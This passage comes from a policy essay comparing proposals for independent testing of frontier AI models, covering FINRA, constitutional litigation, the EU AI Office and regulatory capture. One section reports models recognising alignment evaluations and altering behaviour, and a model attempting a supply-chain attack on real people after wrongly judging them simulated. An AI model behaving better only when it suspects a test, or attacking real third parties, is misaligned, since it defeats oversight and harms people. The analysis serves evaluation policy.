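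The rule could apply to models from any country, whether open or closed. A foreign company that sells access over the internet would lose its American customers if it refused to take part. Kahn thinks strict standards could even spread to the rest of the world, much as many countries' drug regulators rely on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. But a government that built a model for its own military would not care about American customers, so the rule would give it no reason to submit the model.

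The rule would have less effect on open-weight models. The government could stop American companies from hosting one that failed, but a foreign developer could still post the weights abroad for anyone to download. Hassabis also expects Frontier Labs to work with the Standards Body on critical vulnerabilities discovered after release, but fixes would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

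If the danger became serious enough, the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Hassabis gives this idea half a sentence and does not say what would trigger a slowdown, whether companies would have to obey, or whether they would limit training runs or only delay releases.

Companies that agree with each other to hold back their products may also break competition law, though government supervision could help protect them. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix their members' commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise the rates. An agreement to slow AI development would probably need a similar legal basis, which a body without federal oversight would lack.

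### How FINRA works and what Hassabis borrows from it

Almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the American public must belong to FINRA by law, so expulsion ends most of a firm's business. FINRA itself is a not-for-profit corporation in Delaware, according to FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025). It regulates its members as follows:

1. Member firms pay fees, which depend on such things as their revenue and the number of brokers they employ.
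2. FINRA writes rules on how firms must treat customers and keep records. The SEC has to approve most of these rules before they take effect.
3. FINRA's staff inspect the firms and bring disciplinary cases, which FINRA's own hearing panels decide.
4. The panels can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it.
5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

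| | FINRA | Hassabis's Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary at first; later, frontier models must pass before US release |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry, with no formula for sharing the cost |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Includes independent experts; he mentions an independent majority only in the interview |
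| Rules | SEC approves most of them | Federal oversight, but no specific agency or approval process |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Loss of the US market for a model that fails; no fines |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None in the essay |

Hassabis adopts FINRA's funding model and the principle of federal supervision, but he leaves most of the enforcement system unspecified. The Standards Body would examine the products of a handful of companies before release, whereas FINRA mainly supervises the ongoing conduct of thousands of firms.

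FINRA's record gives some reason to worry about leniency. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some larger firms consider an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have been given the label.

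A board with an independent majority might not prevent this. FINRA's board already has more public than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues note that public members can also have conflicts of interest, which may gradually change the board's priorities.

### The constitutional doubt about private regulators

A compulsory test would raise a constitutional question that FINRA has litigated for years. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, who exercises it through supervised officers. Critics argue that a private corporation exercises this power without the same accountability when it punishes people for breaking federal law or bars them from doing business.

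The leading case is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine, a brokerage, had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. The panel ordered the firm to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine sued that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case to expel the firm after determining that it had violated the order more than 35,000 times. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2023), halted the expulsion in July while it considered Alpine's argument that FINRA's hearing officers were unlawfully exercising executive power.

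In November 2024 the court ruled that FINRA could not use this fast-track process to expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. The judges avoided the larger question of whether FINRA has too much executive power, as Notice & Comment's *DC Circuit Review* explains. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. The Justice Department had called it an "especially poor vehicle for review" at that stage, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC now reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

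The case returned to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She rejected the claim that Congress and the SEC had handed FINRA too much power, reasoning that FINRA "is subordinate to the SEC". Alpine also claimed a right to a jury trial, but Howell said it would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that the firm planned another appeal.

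Other judges have been less comfortable with FINRA. In March 2026 a federal court in North Carolina dismissed a broker's challenge, *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), for lack of jurisdiction. But in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026), his lawyers quoted the court as acknowledging that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design". In June another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for the regulators against a financial firm's owner but raised doubts about how they try cases without juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

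These rulings suggest that a private body can hold considerable power if a government agency closely supervises it. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan is fairly safe legally, because nobody has to obey the Standards Body. In the compulsory stage, a court might compare a failed test to Alpine's expulsion and require an agency to review the result before it took effect. An agency with its own AI specialists could do this quickly, but one without them would have to approve findings it did not understand or take a long time to review them. Black's lawyers say the SEC took 11 years to reduce his penalty.

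### Models that recognise tests

The plan's weakest premise is that someone can show an assessment to be "effective and robust". Nguyen and colleagues write that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment", and they think a standards body should say openly that its early results deserve only provisional confidence.

Held-out tests would stop a model from memorising the questions, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

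A model can be aware of a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, so the model did not necessarily behave differently in 96% of the tests. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect by examining the model's internal workings. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

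A simple formula shows why this matters for a pass mark. Let a be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, f₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and f₂ the rate when it does not. The testers then see:

observed rate of misbehaviour = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

Suppose the Standards Body passes any model that misbehaves in less than 1% of test scenarios. One model suspects a test in 96% of them and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 scenarios, it takes 40 to be real and misbehaves in four, so it passes with a rate of 0.4%. If it never suspected a test while working for customers, it would misbehave 10% of the time, 25 times as often as in testing. But if a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, its result is accurate even if it suspects one 96% of the time. Testers cannot tell from the overall score which kind of model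 they have.

Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A developer could therefore not dismiss a failed assessment by saying that the model knew it was in a test.

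A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of dangerous abilities. If a model writes a working exploit, it has that ability whether or not it detected the test. If it does not write one, it may lack the ability, it may be deliberately underperforming, or the testers may have prompted it badly. A pass mark is therefore better at identifying dangerous models than at certifying safe ones, and Hassabis's plan would need it to do both.

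### Who decides that the voluntary stage is over

A record of releases without disasters would prove little at first. Suppose that n models pass the assessment and none causes a catastrophe, and that each had the same independent chance q of causing one. The largest q consistent with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the solution of:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Developers released six models in three months in early 2026. At that pace, n would be 24 after a year, and the chance of a catastrophe from each approved model could still be as high as 12%.

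The Standards Body could check its testers by having researchers deliberately train a model to behave dangerously in certain situations, then seeing whether the testers found out. Separate teams could also assess the same model without seeing each other's results. But even a good assessment covers only one version of a model, and companies keep changing their models. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular version.

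Hassabis does not say who would decide when the evidence was good enough. If the Standards Body decided, the companies that fund it would have a stake in the answer. A developer that feared failing the tests would have reason to call them unproven, while one that expected to pass might support them as an obstacle to its rivals. A supervising agency would be more neutral, but it might depend on the same small group of experts. Whoever decided, Congress would probably have to make the tests compulsory, and Amodei's main worry is that Congress acts too slowly.

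Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who leads research at the non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he told Kahn that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Congress could provide one by setting in advance the date when the tests become mandatory. The supervising agency could postpone that date once, if the testers failed agreed checks, and would have to publish its reasons. Companies would then have less to gain from arguing that the tests needed more time.

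## The three plans compared in mid-July: where they agree and where they differ

On 16 July, two days after Hassabis published his plan, Axios reported that he, Altman and Amodei were "converging on the same diagnosis and remarkably similar prescriptions". It listed five points of agreement: independent testing, one governing system, American leadership, the main dangers, and rules for only a small class of models. It said they disagreed over whether the government should be the sole final referee.

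All three men thought that frontier models had become too dangerous for developers alone to check, but their proposals differ more than Axios suggested. Altman's are the hardest to compare because his article was about an international forum. OpenAI's position on American rules is in the federal blueprint it published in June.

### The five claimed agreements

Hassabis wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before the public could use them, and OpenAI's blueprint would have the government's testing office, CAISI, evaluate the most capable models before release. Axios wrote that Amodei wanted outside examination before release too, and his essay calls for mandatory third-party testing. But under Anthropic's framework, the developer runs the tests for each release, and an outside evaluator reviews the risk report that the company publishes every six months. A model released a month after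 one report could be on sale for five months before the next, and the framework does not require the evaluator to examine it sooner.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the consensus more carefully, writing that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees that third parties should test" AI systems and that the results should inform standards and policy. This is accurate, but it doesn't specify when the testing happens or whether anyone has to act on the results.

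The claim about one governing system is the weakest. Axios said the three men were proposing bodies that set standards, certify compliance and can limit access to dangerous models. The Next Web changed this to "a single body". Only Hassabis proposes something close to that, and only once his tests become compulsory. Anthropic would divide the work among developers, evaluators and a federal agency. OpenAI would have CAISI set standards and certify private assessors, but CAISI could not keep a model off the market. Altman's forum might withhold access from countries and companies that broke its rules, which is different from withholding a model because it is dangerous. All three men cited existing regulators as precedents, but those regulators (the FAA, FINRA and the IAEA) have little in common.

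Axios combined two claims about American leadership. The first, that the United States should lead internationally, is broadly right. Altman wants a "US-led" forum, and Hassabis describes a "US-initiated" effort that he hopes will lead to an international consensus. Amodei prefers a coalition of democracies in which each country keeps its own authority.

Axios also said that all three wanted national rules in place of a patchwork of state laws, which describes OpenAI's view. OpenAI supports what it calls reverse federalism, in which states first pass similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national law that overrides state rules on frontier safety. Lehane wrote on 15 July that states could create a de facto national standard by copying one another, but should not have to manage major national security risks. Anthropic, however, wants states to keep "full authority to legislate" unless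 Congress passes a strong federal law. Hassabis does not mention state law.

Besides the cyber and biological threats that Axios named, Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI all worry about losing control of AI systems and about AI that speeds up its own development. They differ on what to test. Anthropic makes automated research one of its four test areas, and OpenAI wants CAISI to urgently develop ways of measuring it. Hassabis mentions "recursively self-improving systems" as a coming challenge but does not include automated research in his list of tests. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there is no agreed way to measure automated research, and warned that whoever writes the benchmark will in effect decide what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would write the benchmark with the companies' help, using measurements they supplied.

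None of the three wanted a broad crackdown. Amodei even argued that regulators should prepare to approve drugs faster, because AI could overwhelm a process that typically takes seven or eight years. But narrow rules also suit the companies. The institute called OpenAI's focus on catastrophes defensible, because they would do the worst harm, but also convenient. That focus leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, which drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies. Hassabis's proposed tests leave them out too. Amodei at least proposed separate help for people who lose work.

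Competitors' praise for Hassabis's proposal made the three plans seem closer than they were. According to The Next Web, Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point". The proposal was easy to praise because its first stage was voluntary.

### The design choices side by side

In the table, the Altman column combines his forum with OpenAI's blueprint. "Silent" means that the plan has no specific rule on the point.

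| Design choice | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | More than 10²⁵ training operations, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Being among the "most capable" models; no number given | Scores on benchmarks chosen by the Standards Body |
| Who tests | The developer, with reviews by a private or government evaluator | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | The Standards Body, with help from federal agencies, National Laboratories and outside auditors |
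| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory once CAISI is ready | Voluntary at first, mandatory later |
| Who can stop a release | A federal agency, possibly only through a court | Nobody except the developer | Nobody except the developer at first; later, a model that fails cannot enter the US market |
| Who pays | Undecided; options include government money and a common industry fund | Congress funds CAISI and developers hire auditors; silent on the forum | Mostly industry |
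| Open-weight models | Silent | Silent | Included if they reach the benchmark scores |
| Foreign models | Silent | Silent, except that federal agencies could not use unevaluated systems | Included if they reach the benchmark scores |
| State law | Remains unless Congress passes an equally strong federal system | Federal law overrides state rules on the same risks | Silent |
| International reach | A coalition of democracies with compatible rules | A US-led forum that offers access to those who follow its rules | A US body first, then shared international standards |
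| Models used only inside the company | Included in risk reports if substantially riskier than public models | Periodic outside assessments | Silent |

A plan can cover open-weight models without mentioning them. Anthropic's framework would apply to any company that met its compute and financial conditions, whether the company sold access to its model or gave the weights away. But the framework does not explain how an agency should deal with a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

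### What the federal government would do

Amodei wants the federal government to be able to decide that a model must come off the market. Hassabis wants it to oversee a private body that makes the technical judgement. In Altman's international plan, the federal government's main job is to bring other governments together to agree on standards.

At home, OpenAI would also make the federal government the main tester, giving it more of the testing than the other two plans do but no power to stop a release. Hassabis, by contrast, would leave most of the testing to a private body and eventually make its verdicts legally binding.

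In a passage Reece quotes, Altman wrote that democratic processes, not "a small number of companies in San Francisco", should settle the most important decisions about the use of AI. Whether to release a model that government scientists consider dangerous is surely one of those decisions, yet OpenAI's blueprint leaves it to the company. OpenAI could reply that elected representatives would write the rules and companies would only apply them, as in most industries, but that reply is less convincing because none of the proposed rules forbids such a release.

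A better argument for OpenAI's approach is that, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted, it avoids putting "a single government censor" between a company and its customers. Such a censor was a practical concern after the June order against Anthropic. The institute still thought that giving up the only firm means of stopping a model was a real loss for safety.

Amodei and Hassabis try to keep that power while making it harder to abuse. Amodei would limit the agency to listed violations and let companies go to court, and Hassabis would move the technical judgement outside the government. But his Standards Body would depend on its supervising agency for its authority, so a hostile administration could put pressure on the body through the agency. Amodei's safeguards are more useful here because a company could ask a judge to enforce them. Hassabis could add similar ones to his plan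 without changing who runs the tests.

### Combining the plans in layers

The plans do not have to be alternatives. Amodei would allow private organisations to evaluate models if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis's Standards Body could be one of these. Lehane also described state, federal and international efforts as levels that could build on one another. A combined system might work like this:

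1. Congress decides which models need testing and makes it compulsory.
2. The Standards Body tests each of these models before release and reports the results to a federal agency.
3. The agency checks that the testing was sound and can block a dangerous model, subject to review by a court.
4. Members of Altman's forum accept the results, so developers do not have to repeat the same tests in every country.

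Each plan would supply something the others lack. The Standards Body could help build the independent evaluation system that Anthropic's framework needs. Anthropic's framework offers a model for the supervising agency and appeals process that Hassabis's plan lacks. Combining the plans would also give Altman's forum a national regulator able to enforce the forum's standards on American companies.

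The main obstacle is that OpenAI explicitly opposes letting CAISI block a release. Congress would also have to decide whether a model stays off the market while a case is pending, as in Hassabis's compulsory stage, or goes on sale in the meantime, as in Anthropic's framework.

The funding rules are easier to reconcile. Anthropic's ban on financial ties between evaluators and developers doesn't rule out a common industry fund, so the Standards Body could probably comply if its directors from AI companies took no part in individual reviews.

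Agreement on state law would be harder to reach. A law based on OpenAI's blueprint would probably not meet Anthropic's condition for overriding state rules, because it would not let the government block anything.

A careless combination could also be weaker than Amodei's plan alone. If Congress chose Anthropic's option of limiting the agency to listed violations and made the Standards Body the only evaluator, a lenient finding from that industry-funded body could leave the agency with no grounds to act. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency order a second evaluation from government scientists. Anthropic suggests that government evaluators could eventually supplement or replace private ones.

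Four hypothetical cases show how the plans would differ in practice. Each plan is considered separately, on the assumption that it is in force and the companies obey it.

### A closed American model that fails a biology test

A large American company plans to release a closed model, one that customers can use only through the company's servers. Twenty days before the launch, outside testers find that it gives serious help to people trying to make a biological weapon. The company needs 12 days to build better filters, and the testers need another 10 to check them, so the work will finish two days after the planned launch.

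In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the company can launch on time with unchecked filters or no filters. In the compulsory stage, it has to wait until the model passes, which delays the launch by at least two days. Hassabis does not say whether a failed model starts a new 30-day review or goes to the front of the queue.

OpenAI's blueprint lets the company launch on the planned day if it publishes CAISI's findings and its own response. Altman's forum might have helped define what counts as a failure, but it has no announced role in individual releases.

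Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could do little during the 20 days unless the company had already broken another rule. Once the model was on sale, a finding of catastrophic risk would let the agency seek a fine or a restriction, perhaps a provisional one that took effect at once. The company might wait to avoid losing the product on its first day.

The result also depends on whether the test takes safeguards into account. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but have filters that reliably block the explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI would both judge the risk with the safeguards in place. Hassabis writes mainly about testing capabilities and does not say whether a model with dangerous capabilities could pass if its filters were good enough. A closed model probably should pass in that case, provided the testers have tried hard to get around the filters.

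### A Chinese open-weight model at the frontier

A Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that matches the best American systems, and within hours people have copied it to computers around the world. Filters matter much less in this case, because users can modify the model to remove them.

Hassabis is the only one of the three who explicitly includes such a model. As long as participation is voluntary, the developer can ignore the Standards Body. Hassabis says that being a Frontier Lab would carry "significant prestige", but a company that already matches the American leaders may not need the label. Even a compulsory test would only keep a failed model out of American products and cloud services.

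Open weights have one advantage for testers, who can download the model and examine it on their own computers without the developer's cooperation and with no chance of the developer recording secret test questions. The Standards Body could therefore publish a warning soon after the release, though too late to prevent it.

Anthropic's rules might apply to a foreign developer that met the compute and financial conditions, but a smaller Chinese laboratory could match the most capable models without earning or spending enough to be covered. The framework also has no special rule for foreign companies. Its measures to protect society, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be more useful in this case because they work wherever a dangerous model comes from. Amodei would also try to slow foreign developers by restricting their access to advanced chips.

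OpenAI's ban on unevaluated systems would cover only federal agencies, so private companies could still use the model. The blueprint's incident reporting rules would have little effect because, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted, a developer that has released a model's weights cannot see how people use it. The model would also weaken the forum's leverage over other governments.

### A start-up's distilled model

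A start-up distils a much larger model into a small one with 30 billion parameters, using 20 trillion tokens of training text. By the rule of thumb given earlier, this takes:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just over a third of Anthropic's threshold, yet the model scores as well as the frontier models on coding, biology and computer security.

The start-up has no duties under Anthropic's framework because it is below the compute threshold and earns and spends too little. Anthropic does not say whether the start-up's compute total should include the compute used to make the larger model. Under the framework, large developers would have to watch for attempts to copy their models without permission, and the government would create channels for reporting them. These measures would not help if the start-up had permission or the larger model was open.

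Hassabis's plan would cover the small model because of its scores, making the start-up a Frontier Lab. The founders might learn this only after they had finished training and promised customers a launch date. A small team would then have to work with the same testers as Google. The Institute for Security and Technology called the requirements in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier, and the same objection applies to Hassabis's plan. Free testing and help with security would reduce the burden, and the Standards Body could pay for both from the larger companies' contributions.

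OpenAI's blueprint doesn't make clear whether its rules depend more on capability or size. CAISI would evaluate the "most capable" models, which suggests that capability matters more, but the yearly audit would apply only to "large" frontier developers. Congress would have to settle this by writing a threshold.

Hassabis has the best answer to this case because a distilled model can be more capable than the compute used in its final training run suggests. A compute threshold is still useful as an early warning, since a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins but can't run benchmarks until the model exists. A sensible law would apply to any model that crossed either the compute or the benchmark threshold.

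### A model that never leaves the company

A developer could keep its most capable model off the market and run thousands of copies inside the company, writing code and running experiments to build the next model. Even if no customer can use the model, it could deceive the staff who monitor it or attack outside systems, and a thief could steal its weights.

Hassabis's plan would not trigger a review, because the company does not plan to release the model. Even the compulsory stage covers only deployment "in the US market". The model's scores would make the company a Frontier Lab, and the Standards Body would encourage it to protect its systems and vet important staff. But nobody outside the company would have to examine the model.

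OpenAI's main safeguard, the CAISI evaluation, also depends on a public release. Its blueprint partly makes up for this with periodic assessments by certified organisations, which would prioritise "highly capable internal deployments" and progress towards self-improving AI. OpenAI does not say how often these assessments would take place. The assessors would report to CAISI, which could advise policymakers but not restrict the model.

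Anthropic's framework goes further. The model would probably be risky enough to appear in the company's next risk report, which an outside evaluator would review. Anthropic refers to internal use as "deployment", so an agency could argue that its power to restrict deployed models covers internal use too. But if the company started using the model the day after publishing a report, the next report might be six months away, and by then the model could have helped to build its successor.

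A strict rule on releases could even widen the gap between the systems inside the companies and the ones that outsiders have tested, even if every company obeyed it. If a model fails its test and the company spends four months fixing it, the public is safer during those months, but the company can keep using the model for research. Its competitors can do the same with their own failed models.

California's law, with its quarterly confidential summaries, already deals with internal use more directly than Hassabis's plan does. If Congress overrode that law before the periodic assessments OpenAI proposes were in place, officials would know less about internal models than they did in July 2026.

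A better rule would count time from a company's first substantial use of a model, whether inside or outside the company. It would need an exception for ordinary experiments, since developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Amodei addressed internal use again in his November proposals.

### The European Commission's powers since 2 August

While the Americans debated these plans, the European Union already had a law granting some of the same powers. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists the office's three main powers as demanding documents, evaluating a model with access to its source code, and requiring the developer to take action. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual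 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the strongest measures. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may hold a formal dialogue first and make any promises the developer makes there legally binding. Amodei's plan is the closest to this, since under both a model can go on sale without prior approval and a public authority can intervene. But the Commission can rely on its own evaluation, whereas Anthropic would let Congress bar an American agency from doing so.

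In the biology case, the Commission might already know about the model because developers must notify it when they are building one of the most advanced systems. It could ask for information quickly, but 20 days would leave little time for a full evaluation and a formal demand.

The European rules would cover the Chinese model if its developer placed it on the EU market, because the European Commission applies them wherever a developer is based. Open-source models are exempt from some of the rules unless they pose "systemic risk", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. The Commission could order a recall, but it would be no better able than Washington to recover downloaded copies.

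European law handles the distilled model better than Anthropic's framework does. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same number Anthropic uses. But according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), its guidelines also count the computing used for the original model when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. The law also has a capability test, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* describes as whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model using other criteria.

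The rules on internal use are less clear in Europe too. An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts some models that a company uses purely for its own processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, so a company could argue that a model helping to build its successor is still part of research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found some remaining uncertainty about general-purpose models used internally.

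The European Commission said that informal technical discussions with developers would remain its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. The Commission may have little alternative at first, because its unit responsible for the riskiest models is small. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

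## The dispute over capture and open models, July and August

Altman, Elon Musk, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Anthropic's Jack Clark praised Hassabis's essay within days. Nadella said the goal was "a frontier ecosystem that promotes innovation and choice", and Clark called the framework "excellent", according to The Next Web. Kahn reported that David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, told people the idea had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

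Hassabis himself was part of the plan's appeal. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) pointed out that he lives in London, has a Nobel Prize and has mostly stayed out of Silicon Valley's feuds. The plan also suited the White House because it didn't require a licence at first and cost taxpayers little.

Others distrusted it for the same reasons. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of the harm. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers did not. Critics made this charge of regulatory capture against all three plans.

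### How safety rules could entrench large companies

The argument begins with the fixed costs of compliance. A developer that has to submit its models for testing needs staff to prepare the submission, answer the testers' questions and keep records, and a small company needs almost as many staff for this as a large one. If this costs $5 million a year, a developer with a research budget of $1 billion would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while a start-up with a budget of $20 million would spend 25%.

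Studies of other regulations support this, although the effects are smaller than in my example. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a Tech Trenches blog essay with the fullest version of the capture argument, cites a 2010 study for the US Small Business Administration. That study estimated that federal rules cost $10,585 per employee each year in firms with fewer than 20 people and $7,755 in firms with more than 500. Other researchers have contested those figures. There is better evidence from the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one study found the law reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1%. According to the paper, the most robust finding in this research is that small firms bore the cost while large ones gained from the resulting concentration.

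The second part of the argument is that large companies help write the tests, as they would at first under Hassabis's plan. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that competitors with different designs or fewer resources will struggle to meet them. This can be hard to spot when the standard also serves a good purpose. Hassabis's check for readable reasoning is a sensible safety measure, but it would also count against a start-up whose model reasoned in some other way, even if the model was harmless.

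None of this requires corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that regulators know less about the technology than the companies do and find it hard not to defer to them. The government had little expertise of its own, and by late July the director of its testing office, CAISI, had left after only about three months.

Companies could also gain by influencing the threshold that decides which models need testing. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, supports an industry-funded regulator but concedes that established companies would want to set this boundary to their own advantage. They might not even have to lobby for a change. Tech Trenches cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training becomes about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that costs $270 million to train today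 would cost $10 million in three years:

$270 million ÷ 3³ = $10 million

If the threshold stayed at that model's level of ability, the rules would by then apply to companies that could raise $10 million. The hypothetical $5 million compliance bill would go from less than 2% of the training cost to half of it.

Critics conclude that rules like these would protect the companies that asked for them, whatever the companies' motives. They also doubt that an industry-funded regulator would be strict with its largest members. Tech Trenches cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read every disciplinary case brought from 2008 to 2013 by FINRA, the regulator Hassabis uses as his model. Tuch found that FINRA had sanctioned 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering, which are core parts of investment banking.

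### Which replies to the capture argument work

The most common reply is that small developers would be exempt. This largely answers the fixed-cost objection for companies below the threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the same remedy for data protection, reserving the heaviest duties for the largest firms. Companies above the threshold could probably afford to comply, at least if the threshold measures computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would then be a small fraction of development costs, because only a few companies can pay for such large training runs.

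That reasoning works less well for Hassabis's benchmark threshold, which could also apply to a start-up with little money. The start-up would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor, although free testing would reduce the cost without weakening the standard.

Another reply is that independent experts would sit on the board. This bears on who controls the tests and the threshold, but a majority of outsiders may not be enough if the staff still rely on the companies for money and expertise. Thomas suggests stronger protections, in which the supervising government agency would set the threshold and companies that sell computing power would pay a levy, so that no single AI developer could threaten to withdraw its funding. The separation would be incomplete because some of the largest sellers, including Google and Amazon, also build frontier models or invest in companies that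 do.

Tech Trenches proposes using public money, having the secret tests ready from the first day, and putting the rules for updating the threshold into law. Public funding would remove the financial conflict of interest, but Congress would have to keep paying. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much.

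A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes splitting evaluation among several private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to a different federal agency. Comparing their results would show which evaluators were too lenient. CAISI would set the thresholds and a minimum standard for testing, and only the government could keep a company out of the market. Dividing evaluation this way would make it harder for the industry to capture the whole system, although developers might try to have their models assigned to the most lenient body.

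Supporters can also say that a company's interest in a rule does not make its reasons for the rule false. This is true, and it answers the claim that the danger is invented. Mythos found hundreds of bugs that Mozilla's engineers had to fix. Even Tech Trenches agrees that something should stop the sale of a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon. But the reply does not answer the objections about fixed costs and who writes the tests, because a rule can address a real danger and still favour the companies that proposed it.

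Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. By that standard, the companies lobbying against the three plans deserve as much suspicion as the ones behind them. I think the risk of capture is a good reason to change who controls the money, the tests and the threshold, but a poor reason to leave testing to the developers.

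### Kimi K3 and the limits of market access

Open-weight developers have a particular reason to fear these rules. A closed model can still be sold as planned once it is approved, but much of an open model's value is that anyone can take and use it immediately. Tech Trenches points out that an American open-weight developer would have to wait, while a foreign one could publish its model without approval.

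On 16 July, two days after Hassabis's essay, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model anyone could download for free. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Regulators now faced a Chinese open-weight model at the frontier, which had been hypothetical when the three men wrote their plans.

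The American government cannot recall an open model, so it would have to restrict who uses it. But a rule about access to the American market works only on those with something to lose by breaking it, such as a bank or a cloud provider that would obey to avoid a fine. A criminal could still download the weights from a server abroad.

The size of Kimi K3 gives regulators some leverage. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. To run the model, however, a user needs enough memory on AI chips to hold all of them. With 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes at least:

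2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips

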